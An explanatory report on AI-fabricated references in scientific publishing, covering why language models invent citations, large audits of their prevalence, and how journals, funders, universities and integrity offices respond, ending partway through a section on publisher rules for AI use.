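# How journals and research institutions police AI fabrication, and how well enforcement works

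## What AI fabrication in science is and who polices it

AI fabrication in science is false material that generative AI produced and that researchers, knowingly or not, present as genuine in papers, preprints, books or grant applications. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or data on request. Most AI fabrication comes from large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models write by repeatedly predicting what text is likely to come next. A researcher who asks one for a literature summary or a table of results may receive something fluent, well formatted and partly untrue.

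Scientists faked data and cited papers they had never read long before chatbots existed, but chatbots made false material much quicker to produce and easier to include by accident. A 2026 headline from Retraction Watch, a news site that tracks retractions, in which journals withdraw published papers, gives an idea of the scale: *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*. PubMed is the main index of biomedical research.

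No single authority polices AI fabrication in science. Preprint servers, journals, conferences, publishers, universities, funders and national integrity offices each control one part of a researcher's working life. A body that can retract or remove a paper usually cannot discipline its author.

### Why language models invent references

A model trained on a huge body of text learns the form of a reference very well, including the surnames, initials, year, title, journal and page numbers. It learns the particular facts less reliably, because a paper's page numbers can't be worked out from its subject, just as a person's birthday can't be worked out from their name. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) derives a lower limit on error for such arbitrary facts. After the first stage of training, a model should get wrong at least the share of them that appear only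 once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. The paper argues that later training does not cure the problem because most of the tests developers care about give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains.

In *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, Niimi (2025) asked GPT-4.1, without web search, for five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 matched a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched nothing. Accuracy rose with the number of times a work had been cited, and above roughly 1,200 citations the model reproduced the bibliographic record almost word for word. Fabricated references are therefore concentrated in the obscure literature, where a reviewer is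 least likely to find an unfamiliar title suspicious.

Newer models invent citations far less often. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the works ChatGPT cited in short literature reviews were fake. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, sent the same prompts to recent models and found that they rarely invent citations, though some still do. Fake references that are already in print stay there until someone removes them.

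### Five kinds of material

A *nonexistent reference* cites a work that does not exist, whatever the cause. When Niimi asked GPT-4.1 for papers on a marketing technique, it produced a nonexistent article titled "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a volume and page numbers. Some of the surnames, the opening of the title and the journal's name came from different real publications. Joubert and Riedlinger call such mixtures Frankenstein references in *Integrity under pressure*, an editorial in the *Journal of Science Communication*. They warn that the digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent link attached to most papers, may lead to a real article on a different subject. Other nonexistent references are much cruder. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) lists an accepted conference paper with a reference whose preprint number is a long row of X's.

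A *miscitation* points to a real work that does not support the claim attached to it. For example, a manuscript might cite a genuine trial in adults as proof that a drug is safe for infants. Reference checkers, which look up each cited work in bibliographic databases, won't flag it because the trial exists. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the field is far from being able to detect AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete, and that these are a bigger problem than wholly invented ones.

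*Unchecked AI output* is text that the authors evidently did not read before submitting it. The telltale sign is a chatbot's remark to its user left in the paper. Research Information quotes one, "would you like me to make any changes?", from arXiv, the preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. CERN Courier (2026) cites another, an instruction to fill in the real numbers. Such remarks count against the authors because they make the rest of the paper suspect, even though the remarks themselves mislead nobody.

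If the authors delete that instruction and leave the made-up numbers in the table, the paper then contains *invented data or images*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2026) gives the example of a researcher who generates data with AI and claims to have obtained them another way. Its list also includes images that a researcher alters with AI without full disclosure. Intent can be hard to judge here because some smartphone cameras alter pictures automatically, and the user may not know.

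The fifth kind, *undisclosed but accurate AI-written text*, contains nothing false about the research. For example, a researcher might use a chatbot to draft an introduction, then check every statement and reference, correct the mistakes and submit the paper without mentioning the chatbot. This breaks the journal's disclosure rule, which requires authors to state whether and how they used AI. Readers aren't told how the paper was written, but it reports the findings accurately, so this is not fabrication.

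Whether undisclosed AI use breaks a rule depends on where the author submits, but an invented data table is false everywhere. The *Journal of Science Communication* requires a detailed declaration of any generative AI use. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research* reproduces a scheme by David Resnik and Hosseini in which authors must disclose AI drafting but may choose whether to mention a grammar check. An author who didn't mention an AI grammar check would therefore break the journal's rule but comply with the scheme.

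The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership body whose guidelines many journals follow, treats undisclosed AI involvement as a form of misrepresentation that warrants retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*. Accurate text can also be plagiarized. NIH warns that using an AI tool to copy substantial passages without disclosure could be plagiarism. The publisher Frontiers, by contrast, argues in *AI in research* (2026) that the research community should stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct.

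### One manuscript, from grant application to integrity office

A computational biologist at an American university might have a manuscript with forty references, two of which don't exist, without anyone having planned it. In a real case, a psychologist whose single-author paper contained false references told Retraction Watch that she had worked on it for five years and kept her sources in a reference manager. She said that each round of AI-assisted redrafting added invented references, and that she deleted some, kept others to verify later, and then sent the journal the wrong draft.

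The biologist first reuses the manuscript's background section, with both bad references, in a grant application to NIH. NIH declines to consider applications whose text AI has substantially developed, because it does not regard the ideas as the applicant's own. Two bad references do not show that AI developed the text to that extent, but they may make reviewers trust the applicant less if they look them up. NIH can also refer a suspicion to the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), the federal office that oversees misconduct cases in publicly funded health research. NIH cannot correct or retract anything the applicant publishes.

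Next the biologist posts the manuscript on arXiv, where papers appear before peer review. arXiv's *moderation* is a light screening that stops well short of review. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* that moderators do not systematically audit reference lists, and most nonexistent references get past them. If someone notices one, arXiv can refuse the paper, ban the author for a year, and then require a peer-reviewed venue to accept the author's new papers before arXiv will post them. But it cannot stop the author from sending the same manuscript to a journal, or make anyone hand over laboratory records.

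At the journal, an editor reads the manuscript first and may issue a *desk rejection*, a refusal without peer review. Chairs can do the same at conferences, which publish much of the work in computer science. If the paper passes, outside experts judge its methods and argument. Joubert and Riedlinger call these reviewers a crucial line of defence but accept that peer review was never meant as a forensic audit of reference lists. If a reviewer does catch the two references, the outcome depends on the journal. Taylor & Francis, a large commercial publisher, told Retraction Watch that it returns such papers to their authors, and usually rejects them if the bad references exceed a small proportion or damage the manuscript as a whole. It might well send back a paper with two bad references in forty to be corrected. The *Journal of Science Communication* promises to reject, withdraw or retract any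 manuscript with fabricated references as soon as it finds them. Under either policy, an editor can ask the author for an explanation but has no means of testing it, and a rejected author can submit the paper elsewhere.

Suppose nobody catches them and the paper appears. The journal, with the publisher's ethics staff behind it, can now attach one of three public notices:

- A *correction* amends an error and leaves the findings standing.
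- An *expression of concern* warns readers of a serious doubt that the journal cannot yet settle. COPE's criteria, as Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* sets them out, include evidence of misconduct that an institution is still investigating or has declined to investigate.
- A *retraction* tells readers that the flaws are so serious that they cannot rely on the findings.

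Specialists disagree about whether a journal should correct or retract a paper that contains two fabricated references. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, who led the audit that produced the one-in-277 figure, favours correction when the references are incidental. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of medical journals, would retract the paper.

Unlike individual editors, publishers see submissions to many journals at once, which helps them detect *paper mills*, businesses that produce and sell fake or low-quality papers and authorship slots. Peculiarities that prove little in one manuscript can reveal a pattern when they recur across several journals. When retractions are part of a coordinated scheme, COPE advises journals to say so in the notices, Library Learning Space reports. Publishers cannot, however, dismiss an author or take back a grant.

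The university can dismiss the biologist. A complaint goes to its research integrity officer, and for NIH-funded work the proceeding then follows federal rules. It starts with an assessment of whether the allegation is specific and credible enough to pursue. An inquiry then takes a preliminary look at the evidence, and an investigation examines it in full before a senior official decides the case. ORI's *Guidance Documents* cover interviews, research records, admissions and honest error, which fairly represent what a university can examine and a journal cannot. The university can take custody of files, question co-authors and discipline its employee, but it has to ask the journal to retract the paper.

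The biologist's case may never reach an investigation. According to the University of Arizona's summary of ORI's August 2026 guidance, a nonexistent reference may fall outside the federal definition of fabricated data unless the references are themselves the data, as in a literature review. If so, the two bad references in the biologist's introduction would fall under journal, funder or university rules, which vary. Northwestern's *Research Integrity in the Age of AI* counts serious departures from accepted practices as misconduct alongside fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, and ORI does not require universities to have any policy on generative AI.

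Funders can also act when work they paid for involves misconduct. According to an NIH notice quoted in the University of Maine's *NIH Notice*, the agency may refer AI use to ORI if it discovers that use after making an award. Northwestern lists sponsor actions and repayment of funds among the possible consequences of misconduct. Blaming the software is no defence, because the National Science Foundation, which funds most other fields, includes acts committed through AI-based tools in its definition of misconduct. But a funder has no authority over the researcher's job or the journal.

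The national integrity office is the last to act. In the United States, this is the Office of Research Integrity (ORI), which works under *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) rule that governs the whole procedure. ORI reviews the university's findings and can make its own. HHS can then impose remedies up to debarment, which bars a person from federal funding for a set period. ORI depends on universities to investigate, and it does not police research funded by other agencies or private donors. It also completes few cases, and reported only two misconduct cases in 2025 (Travis, *US Office of Research Integrity Reported Just Two Misconduct Cases in 2025*).

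In Sweden, by contrast, a national committee decides misconduct cases itself. It dismissed a case against a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Complainants alleged that the professor's book contained invented references, and the professor denied the allegation.

### Why editors judge papers and institutions judge people

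Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, told Retraction Watch that PLOS does not automatically class fabricated references as misconduct. Misconduct involves intent, she said, and "whether an issue qualifies as research misconduct is addressed at the institutional level".

The division between journals and institutions follows from what each can find out. From the paper alone, an editor can establish that two references do not exist and can usually judge whether the conclusions hold without them. The paper does not show whether the author invented the references, trusted a chatbot, or uploaded the wrong file. Settling that requires reading drafts and chat logs and interviewing people, and only an employer has the standing to insist on this. The editor does not need to know which of these happened, because an honest mistake misleads readers as much as a deliberate one.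 COPE therefore tells journals not to hold up a notice while a university investigates.

So a journal may retract a paper even when there was no misconduct, for example because the author lost track of a draft. A university can also find misconduct in a grant application that never became a paper, in which case there is nothing to retract.

In practice, correcting the literature is hard to separate from punishing authors, because notices and refusals hurt the people named on the paper. COPE's position, which the publisher MDPI repeats in *Amending the Scientific Record*, is that retraction exists to correct the literature and not to punish authors. Yet Bauchner and Rivara support retraction partly as a deterrent, because it might make authors check their references more carefully. The arXiv ban is closer to punishment. Thomas Dietterich, explaining it for arXiv, argues that if the authors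 plainly did not check the model's output, "we can't trust anything in the paper". But the penalty applies to the author for a year and to everything that author submits afterwards, and arXiv does not have to establish what the author intended.

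## How much fabricated material reaches the literature

Nearly all studies so far have measured nonexistent references, because they are the easiest kind of fabrication to count. Anyone can search for a cited paper, and a careful author should almost never cite one that does not exist, whereas an investigator needs the author's records to test a suspicious data table. The counts therefore leave out invented data and miscitations.

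Two teams published large-scale counts of fabricated references in May 2026. Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia, the source of the one-in-277 figure, checked references individually in biomedical papers. Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references in four collections of papers that they could not match to any known work, and used the rise in that share since ChatGPT's release as their measure of fabrication. Their method gives a fuller total but, unlike Topaz's, doesn't identify particular papers that journals can act on.

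### Judging references one at a time

Topaz's group audited the open-access papers in PubMed Central, the US National Library of Medicine's free archive of biomedical articles. According to Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026), the audit covered 2,471,758 papers dated from 1 January 2023 to 18 February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references. The group kept the 97.1 million references that had a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed gives every paper it indexes, and used software to compare them with records in PubMed, Crossref (a registry of DOIs), OpenAlex (an open catalogue of scholarly works) and Google Scholar.

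The software logged a fabrication only when none of the databases held the cited work. If the work existed but its identifier pointed to the wrong paper, the software logged an ordinary reference error. The group used AI to tell fabrications from formatting differences, such as an informally shortened title.

The audit found 4,046 nonexistent references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch printed the total as 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits, and that number has also circulated. Topaz's own school, Columbia Nursing, gives 4,046 in *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), as does the University of Eastern Finland, a co-author's employer, in its announcement.

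In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one nonexistent reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. The monthly rate was flat throughout 2023 and began to climb steeply in the middle of 2024.

Of the affected papers, 91% had one or two nonexistent references and 246 had three or more. In one paper, 18 of the 30 references were nonexistent. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two probably reflect honest mistakes by authors who did not check an AI tool's output. The audit can't distinguish these mistakes from paper mill activity or deliberate misconduct, which the group also lists as possible causes, because all three would look the same in a reference list.

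### Measuring the rise since ChatGPT

Zhao and colleagues collected about 111 million references from papers dated 2020 to 2025. About 44 million came from arXiv, 21 million from bioRxiv, the main preprint server for the life sciences, and 27 million from SSRN, which hosts working papers in economics, law and other social sciences. Another 19 million came from a random tenth of PubMed Central. The team excluded the 18.2% of references that give no title, which is common in parts of physics, and ran the rest through three rounds of matching.

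In the first round they searched a combined index of OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, another large catalogue, for the twenty titles closest to the cited one. They accepted a title if it differed from the cited one by at most three single-character edits, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter, or if the insertions and deletions needed to turn one into the other came to at most a tenth of their combined length. These rules allow for typing errors and cut-off titles. For example, *HalluCitation Matters* reproduces a database entry that cuts the last three words from a real paper's title, leaving "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural". The second rule would match it to the full title.

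In the second round, the team rechecked the references that had failed the first. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to identify items that were not academic works, such as news articles and government reports, and dropped them. The software that split references into fields had sometimes mistaken a journal's name for a title, so the team also used the model to extract the titles again and repeated the search. After both rounds, 1.54% of references remained unmatched.

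In the third round, the team searched Google Scholar and counted a reference as real if they found a record of the paper itself, a citation-only entry with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title. They required three because Google Scholar creates an entry for a work if an indexed paper cites it, so a single citation of a nonexistent paper can produce a matching record. After this round, the share of unmatched references on arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central was below 1% in every month of the six years. On SSRN it rose to several percent in 2025.

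Some of these leftovers still refer to real papers, either in journals that the databases cover badly or with titles that the author translated into English. Others refer to works that don't exist, but predate chatbots. The librarian Aaron Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, followed up one nonexistent work and found citations to it in papers dated 2019 and 2021. He attributes such cases to typing errors, reference lists copied without checking, and faulty memory.

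Zhao and colleagues therefore needed a baseline, and they took November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release. They fitted the regression

U = α + ε_t + γ_v + η

where U is 1 for an unmatched reference and 0 for a matched one, α is a constant, and γ_v allows for the fact that references to some journals and conferences always match badly. The term η is random error. The quantity of interest is ε_t, the amount by which the chance of an unmatched reference in month t exceeds the chance in November 2022, with the mix of cited venues held constant. Multiplying ε_t by the number of references that month gives an estimate of the nonexistent ones.

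Suppose 0.25% of references were unmatched at the baseline and 0.65% are unmatched now. In a month with a million references, 6,500 would be unmatched, 4,000 more than at the baseline rate. About 62% of the unmatched references would then be AI inventions, but they can't be individually identified from this calculation.

The estimate for 2025 is 146,932 nonexistent references across the four collections. This figure is approximate because the team projected the final months of the year from an exponential growth curve fitted to the monthly counts. On arXiv, the excess reached roughly 0.5% of references by August 2025. It was between 0.11% and 0.24% in most PubMed Central journals, similar on bioRxiv, and several times arXiv's level on SSRN. PubMed Central and arXiv account for most of the total because they contribute far more references.

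The method assumes that, without AI, the share of false alarms would have stayed at its 2022 level. This assumption could be wrong if, for example, the databases had become slower to index new papers. To test it, eight students took 100 unmatched references from each collection, all from the third quarter of 2025, and searched the web for them without AI tools. In all four collections, the share they judged nonexistent matched the regression's estimate within the margin of error. With only 100 references per collection, that margin is close to ten percentage points either way, so the check rules out a large error but not a modest one.

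### Rates per paper and rates per reference

The same evidence can look alarming or trivial depending on whether papers or references are counted. On Topaz's figures, one in 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 has at least one nonexistent reference, and an affected paper has about 1.6 on average. The papers in his audit averaged about 39 references with PubMed identifiers, so 277 papers contain roughly 10,900, and about one in 6,900 references does not exist. A paper counts as affected if any of its references fails, so the gap between the two rates widens as reference lists get longer.

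Reports of the audit also mix in another measure. Tay points out that it counts nonexistent references, not affected papers. It rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. By comparison, one paper in 277 is 36 affected papers per 10,000. The much-quoted twelvefold increase is in references, while the share of affected papers rose about tenfold.

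The difference in units does not fully explain the gap between Zhao's and Topaz's estimates. The PubMed Central papers in Zhao and colleagues' sample have about 51 references each. If between 0.11% and 0.24% of those references are nonexistent, and affected papers contain 1.4 on average, as Topaz's do over the whole period, then between one paper in 26 and one in 12 is affected. That is at least ten times Topaz's highest figure, for much the same body of literature.

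The most likely reason is that Topaz's search covered only references with PubMed identifiers, which nonexistent papers should not have. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's story suggested that some have identifiers anyway because few journals ask authors to supply them, so the publisher's or the archive's software probably attached the number of a similar-looking real paper. If so, Topaz's 4,046 is a minimum, possibly far below the total. The larger estimate is a better guide to the total, but it depends on the baseline assumption, which the hand check tested only once.

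### Computer science conferences

Audits of computer science conferences are smaller, but in two of them people confirmed each case. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Yusuke Sakai and two colleagues examined all 17,842 papers from three leading natural language processing conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, in 2024 and 2025. They concentrated on references that mentioned an ACL venue or arXiv, which have good databases, and checked the titles against them. This left 4,104 suspect references in 2,950 papers, which they looked up by hand. They confirmed a reference as nonexistent if they found no such paper, or if at least two key details, such as the authors and page numbers, matched no reliable source.

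The study found 20 affected papers in 2024 and 275 in 2025, a rise from 0.28% to 2.59% of all papers. EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six meetings, had 154, or 3.7% of its papers. Of those, 105 had been through the conference's main review process, so workshops with lighter reviewing were not the main source.

Two audits of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, produced very different estimates. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-text detectors, found nonexistent references in 53 of 4,841 papers (1.1%), according to *HALLMARK* (2026), a test set for reference checkers. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) reports that about 5% of papers had at least two nonexistent references, both at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer-security conference.

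Definitions probably explain part of the difference. Russinovich and colleagues count works that do not exist and real works with substantially wrong author lists, but not ordinary slips such as a wrong year, a wrong venue or a variant spelling of a name. They call their cases "likely" hallucinations because software checks each reference against several databases, then searches the web for those it cannot find. Some cases may be human mistakes in copying author lists. They also audited two other machine-learning conferences, ICLR and ICML, and found that usually under 1% of references failed. A few papers had five or more failures, and some award-winning papers had likely hallucinations too.

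Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) set the strictest standard in *Testing Our Foundations*, a paper for a February 2027 conference. They narrowed 113,588 references from computing-education papers published since 2021 to 464 suspect ones, and searched for each of those by hand. They confirmed 30 false references in 14 papers, all from 2025 and 2026. At the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the field's main meeting, the number of false references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when they appeared in 2.3% of papers.

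Only 13 of the 30 cite works that do not exist. The other 17 give a real title with invented or wrong authors, some of them prominent scholars in the field who had nothing to do with the cited work.

| Audit | Papers | What it counts | Share of papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's group, in Practical Neurology | Biomedical, early 2026 | Work absent from every database | 0.36% |
| GPTZero, in *HALLMARK* | NeurIPS 2025 | Fabricated references | 1.1% |
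| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE symposium 2026 | False details, confirmed by hand | 2.3% |
| *HalluCitation Matters* | EMNLP 2025 | No such work, or two or more key details wrong | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | No such work or wrong authors, at least twice in a paper | About 5% |

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the fields. The biomedical figure would probably rise a good deal if it included references without identifiers, and the computing-education figure comes from a narrow search. When a reference matched nothing in the publisher's own library, Denny and colleagues investigated it only if it appeared to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed a citation to an invented psychology paper.

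### Who writes the affected papers

To find out which authors are involved, Zhao and colleagues paired each paper that had an unmatched reference with a paper from the same month and research area that had none. Before 2023, the last authors on the affected papers, who in many fields are the senior members of the team, had published much less than their counterparts. By 2025 the gap had mostly closed. Relative to their counterparts, these last authors' output roughly doubled on arXiv and bioRxiv and tripled on SSRN, but rose by only about a third in PubMed Central.

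The team thinks this suggests that AI made publishing much easier for these authors. That would explain the pattern, but people with few papers before 2023 are often early in their careers and would have published more by 2025 anyway. Papers by one author or a small team also have much higher rates, perhaps because fewer people check the reference list before submission.

According to the SSRN figures, social science has the highest rate of any field. Within arXiv, the rate is higher in subfields where authors appear to use AI more. The team estimated AI use by running Pangram, an AI-text detector, on 127,182 abstracts. The correlation between estimated AI use and the rate across subfields is 0.44, so differences in AI use would account for about a fifth of the variation. A second detection method gives a correlation of 0.36.

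In Topaz's audit of biomedical papers, review articles had a 57% higher rate of fabricated references than other papers. This is especially worrying because clinical guidelines draw on reviews, and a review's references are its evidence. Topaz told Retraction Watch that large open-access journals and publishers account for a disproportionate share of the problem. One publisher's rate was more than fourteen times that of the most selective journals. He would not name it, because a raw comparison ignores differences in the types of papers publishers put out. His audit covered only open-access papers, so it can't show whether subscription journals do better.

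A journal's standing offers limited protection against fabricated material. Zhao and colleagues sorted PubMed Central journals into ten groups by how often their papers become highly cited. The rate of fabricated material was markedly higher in the bottom group and markedly lower in the top group, with no consistent trend in between.

At EMNLP, the areas with high proportions of affected papers included AI agents, model efficiency, and safety and alignment, all of which were new categories. *HalluCitation Matters* attributes this to the difficulty of finding qualified reviewers for new topics. Authors in those areas may also use AI more, and the audit doesn't separate the two explanations.

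In every field, the typical affected paper has a long list of sound references and one or two bad ones. This holds in all four large collections, in Topaz's audit and at the language conferences. If two of a paper's forty references don't exist, a reviewer who checks five at random will miss both about three times in four.

### How far to trust the counts

Topaz's group excluded about 28.5 million references without PubMed identifiers, 23% of the total. The reader who commented on Retraction Watch's story argued that the most blatant inventions are probably among these. By searching for reference lists that named both "Doe J" and "Smith J" as authors, the reader found more than 300 suspicious articles. One, a materials-science paper outside PubMed, had at least nine references that looked invented. Nobody has audited the 300, but the objection is sound, so the published total is too low.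 The exclusion doesn't undermine the finding of a rise, because Zhao and colleagues also found one, starting at about the same time, in references with and without identifiers.

A related criticism is that Topaz's group did not estimate recall, the share of all nonexistent references that its system flags. The group tested the system on 500 records, but only to estimate precision, the share of flagged references that really are nonexistent. Low recall would again make the total too low. Recall would distort the trend only if it had changed between 2023 and 2026, for example because chatbots had begun to supply more convincing identifiers.

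Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, objected to using AI as a judge. She told Retraction Watch that the letter gives too little detail about how the system works and how the group corrected its errors. Her concern is reasonable, because automated matching alone can produce mostly false alarms. Of the 2,950 papers that software flagged for *HalluCitation Matters*, only 295 proved to have a nonexistent reference.

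Databases cause some of these errors. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed wrong, and in 229 of them the printed paper was correct and the publisher's metadata was wrong. In one record, the surname Chesñevar had become "Ches nevar". The best answer to Flemyng is that the two audits with hand-checked cases also show a steep rise, though they don't confirm that any particular reference on Topaz's list is fabricated.

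Other errors lead to undercounting. Zhao and colleagues match on titles, so they count a reference with a real title and invented authors as genuine. In computing education, 17 of the 30 false references were of that kind. Their rule for Google Scholar also accepts any nonexistent work that enough papers have already cited. Google Scholar already has an entry with several citations for a 2024 paper on "distraction-based attack prompts", but *HalluCitation Matters* could trace no such publication. As such entries accumulate, the same method will miss more false references.

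Fabricated references listed in Google Scholar make it harder to blame AI in any single case, since an author may have copied one in good faith. The evidence that AI drives the overall rise is stronger. The rate of fabricated references was steady for years, rose after chatbots came into wide use, and is higher in papers with signs of AI-assisted writing.

None of these audits measures miscitation, which Mohammad Hosseini of Northwestern considers the larger problem. He called Topaz's analysis simplistic, partly because it treats a reference that supplies a paper's evidence the same as one mentioned in passing. Zhao and colleagues found that nonexistent references tend to name productive, highly cited and male authors, and that the real references in the same papers also tend to name productive and highly cited authors. This suggests that chatbots chose some of the real references too, but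 it is unknown whether those works support the claims attached to them.

The data in these audits also end early, on 18 February 2026 for Topaz's and no later than 1 April for the others. Papers published around then were mostly written in 2025 with that year's models. Newer models invent references less often, which should lower the rate, while wider use of AI and faster writing could raise it. The audits therefore can't show whether the rate is still rising.

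## What publishers, funders and laboratories require

Journals and funders with written rules on AI mostly let researchers use it and hold them responsible for whatever they submit. The rules differ on how much AI help an author must declare, whether a chatbot may be used on the reference list, and what happens when a cited work turns out not to exist.

He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, reviewed AI policies at 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact. In January 2025, 3,556 of these journals required authors to disclose AI use, 1,529 had no identifiable policy, 27 prohibited authors from using AI, and 2 allowed it without disclosure. When He and Bu repeated the review in October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure, most of which had previously had no policy. This raised the share requiring disclosure from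 70% to about 85%.

The categories are a little rough. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini sorted the policies, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash checked the results, and people settled the disagreements. Most disagreements concerned journals that called their policy "open" or "liberal" but still required a declaration. He and Bu classed these policies as disclosure rules. They counted a journal whose only AI rules concerned reviewers or images as having no policy. The census also leaves out lower-ranked journals, so the 85% doesn't represent scientific publishing as a whole.

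Among the journals with disclosure rules, 96.8% allow authors to use AI for writing and editing. Only 62.9% expressly allow grammar checking, presumably because many policies don't mention it separately. He and Bu also found that journals' AI policies have not curbed the growth in AI-assisted academic writing.

### The shared baseline

Many of these policies follow two templates, one from COPE and the other from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations are the model for medical journals.

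In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT's release, COPE (2023) said that an AI tool cannot be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It also has no legal standing, so it can't declare a conflict of interest or sign a copyright agreement. COPE holds human authors fully responsible for the whole manuscript, including the parts a tool produced, and asks them to state in the Methods section, or somewhere similar, which tool they used and how. COPE's statement doesn't mention references. Early in 2023, editors were more worried about authors listing ChatGPT as a co-author than about fabricated references.

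ICMJE's current rules, set out in *Use of AI by Authors*, are more demanding. Authors should describe their AI use in both the cover letter and the paper, review and edit the tool's output, give full citations for quoted material, and never cite AI output as a primary source. An author who doesn't disclose AI use may face corrective action, and in some circumstances a journal may treat this as misconduct.

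In January 2026, ICMJE (2026) added a section on AI, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, that also covers editors, reviewers and publishers. ICMJE asks all of them to disclose which tool they used and for what purpose. It also asks every journal to adopt a similar policy and tell its authors, reviewers and editors about it, but leaves the choice of penalty to the journals.

### How much help an author must declare

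If a researcher asks a chatbot to improve a paper's discussion section and it rewrites half the sentences, most large publishers would expect the researcher to disclose this, but they differ on how much AI editing must be disclosed.

Elsevier's *Generative AI policies for journals*, updated in June 2026, require authors to declare AI use when a tool makes substantive changes to sentence structure or to the organisation of the text. The biologist would therefore have to declare the rewrite. Elsevier exempts basic checks of grammar, spelling and punctuation, as well as specialist software that disabled authors use for accessibility.

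Springer Nature now tells authors, in *AI guidance for researchers, editors and reviewers*, that they should declare AI-assisted copy editing. In an earlier version, *AI guidance for our researchers and communities*, it told them they did not need to. The change closes a loophole, since "copy editing" could describe anything from fixing commas to rewriting a section.

The new rules are still not entirely clear. *Springer Nature journal policies* (2026) classifies AI uses by risk, whatever tool the author chose:

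- Green uses, such as polishing language or cleaning data, are low-risk and add no new intellectual content.
- Amber uses, such as extensive copy editing, drafting explanatory summaries or recommending a statistical test, require human checking and disclosure.
- Red uses are off limits. They include fabricating data, citations or results, handing peer review to a chatbot, and passing off AI-generated conclusions as human work.

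Springer Nature says that disclosing green uses "enhances trust and transparency", which an author could reasonably take to mean that disclosure is optional. But the accompanying questions and answers ask for a declaration even for copy editing. Some uses are red only if the author doesn't disclose them. For example, the list bars authors from using a language model for core research reasoning "without disclosure", which implies that they may do so if they disclose it.

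The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals that includes *JAMA*, updated its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) reports that authors may use AI to prepare a manuscript, search the literature or translate if they disclose it. They don't have to disclose grammar and spelling checks. They may not use AI to draft opinion pieces, letters to the editor or online comments, because editors have seen a surge of these from people with no expertise in the subject. They also may not use AI to help them reply to reviewers.

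Taylor & Francis asks for a statement about "any use" of generative AI, according to Digital Scholarship's *Taylor & Francis Issues Expanded Guidance on AI Application*. The statement must give the tool's full name and version, how the author used it, and why, though Taylor & Francis also describes AI as increasingly helpful for generating ideas, coding and improving language. UKSG's *New Wiley guidelines for researchers on responsible AI use* reports that Wiley's October 2025 guidelines require disclosure of AI use in drafting and editing, study design, data collection, literature review, data analysis and visuals. Wiley wrote the guidelines after 73% of respondents to its own survey said they wanted guidance from publishers.

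*Science* barred all AI-generated text in January 2023 and relaxed the ban that November, according to Balospe's *Journal policy landscape*, an unsigned fact sheet. The journal now allows AI writing assistance if authors declare it, as He and Bu also report. The fact sheet adds that authors must give the exact prompt and the version of the tool.

The place for the declaration also varies. ICMJE wants it in the cover letter and the paper, Taylor & Francis in the Methods or Acknowledgments, and the JAMA Network in the Acknowledgment section. Elsevier wants a separate section immediately before the references. Springer Nature asks for an "AI Use Declaration" at the end of the paper, plus an account in the Methods if the research used AI, but in another answer on the same page it still asks for all such statements in the Methods. Under Cambridge University Press' *Preparing your materials*, an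 author who uses AI for several tasks may have to declare it in several places, because its use in analysis is declared in the methods section and its use in generating visuals in the captions.

The differences between journals' rules are mostly a nuisance for authors, since a paper that one journal rejects may need a new declaration for the next. They also make compliance harder to measure. He and Bu looked for disclosures in methods and acknowledgments sections, so they would have missed a declaration in the separate section that Elsevier prescribes.

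### Who may use AI on the reference list

The JAMA Network would not allow the biologist to use the chatbot to put the forty references into the journal's format. RheumNow reports that the network's journals prohibit authors from using AI to generate or format references and recommend a standard reference manager instead. The editors introduced the rule after receiving more submissions with plausible but nonexistent references, some of which used the names of real authors.

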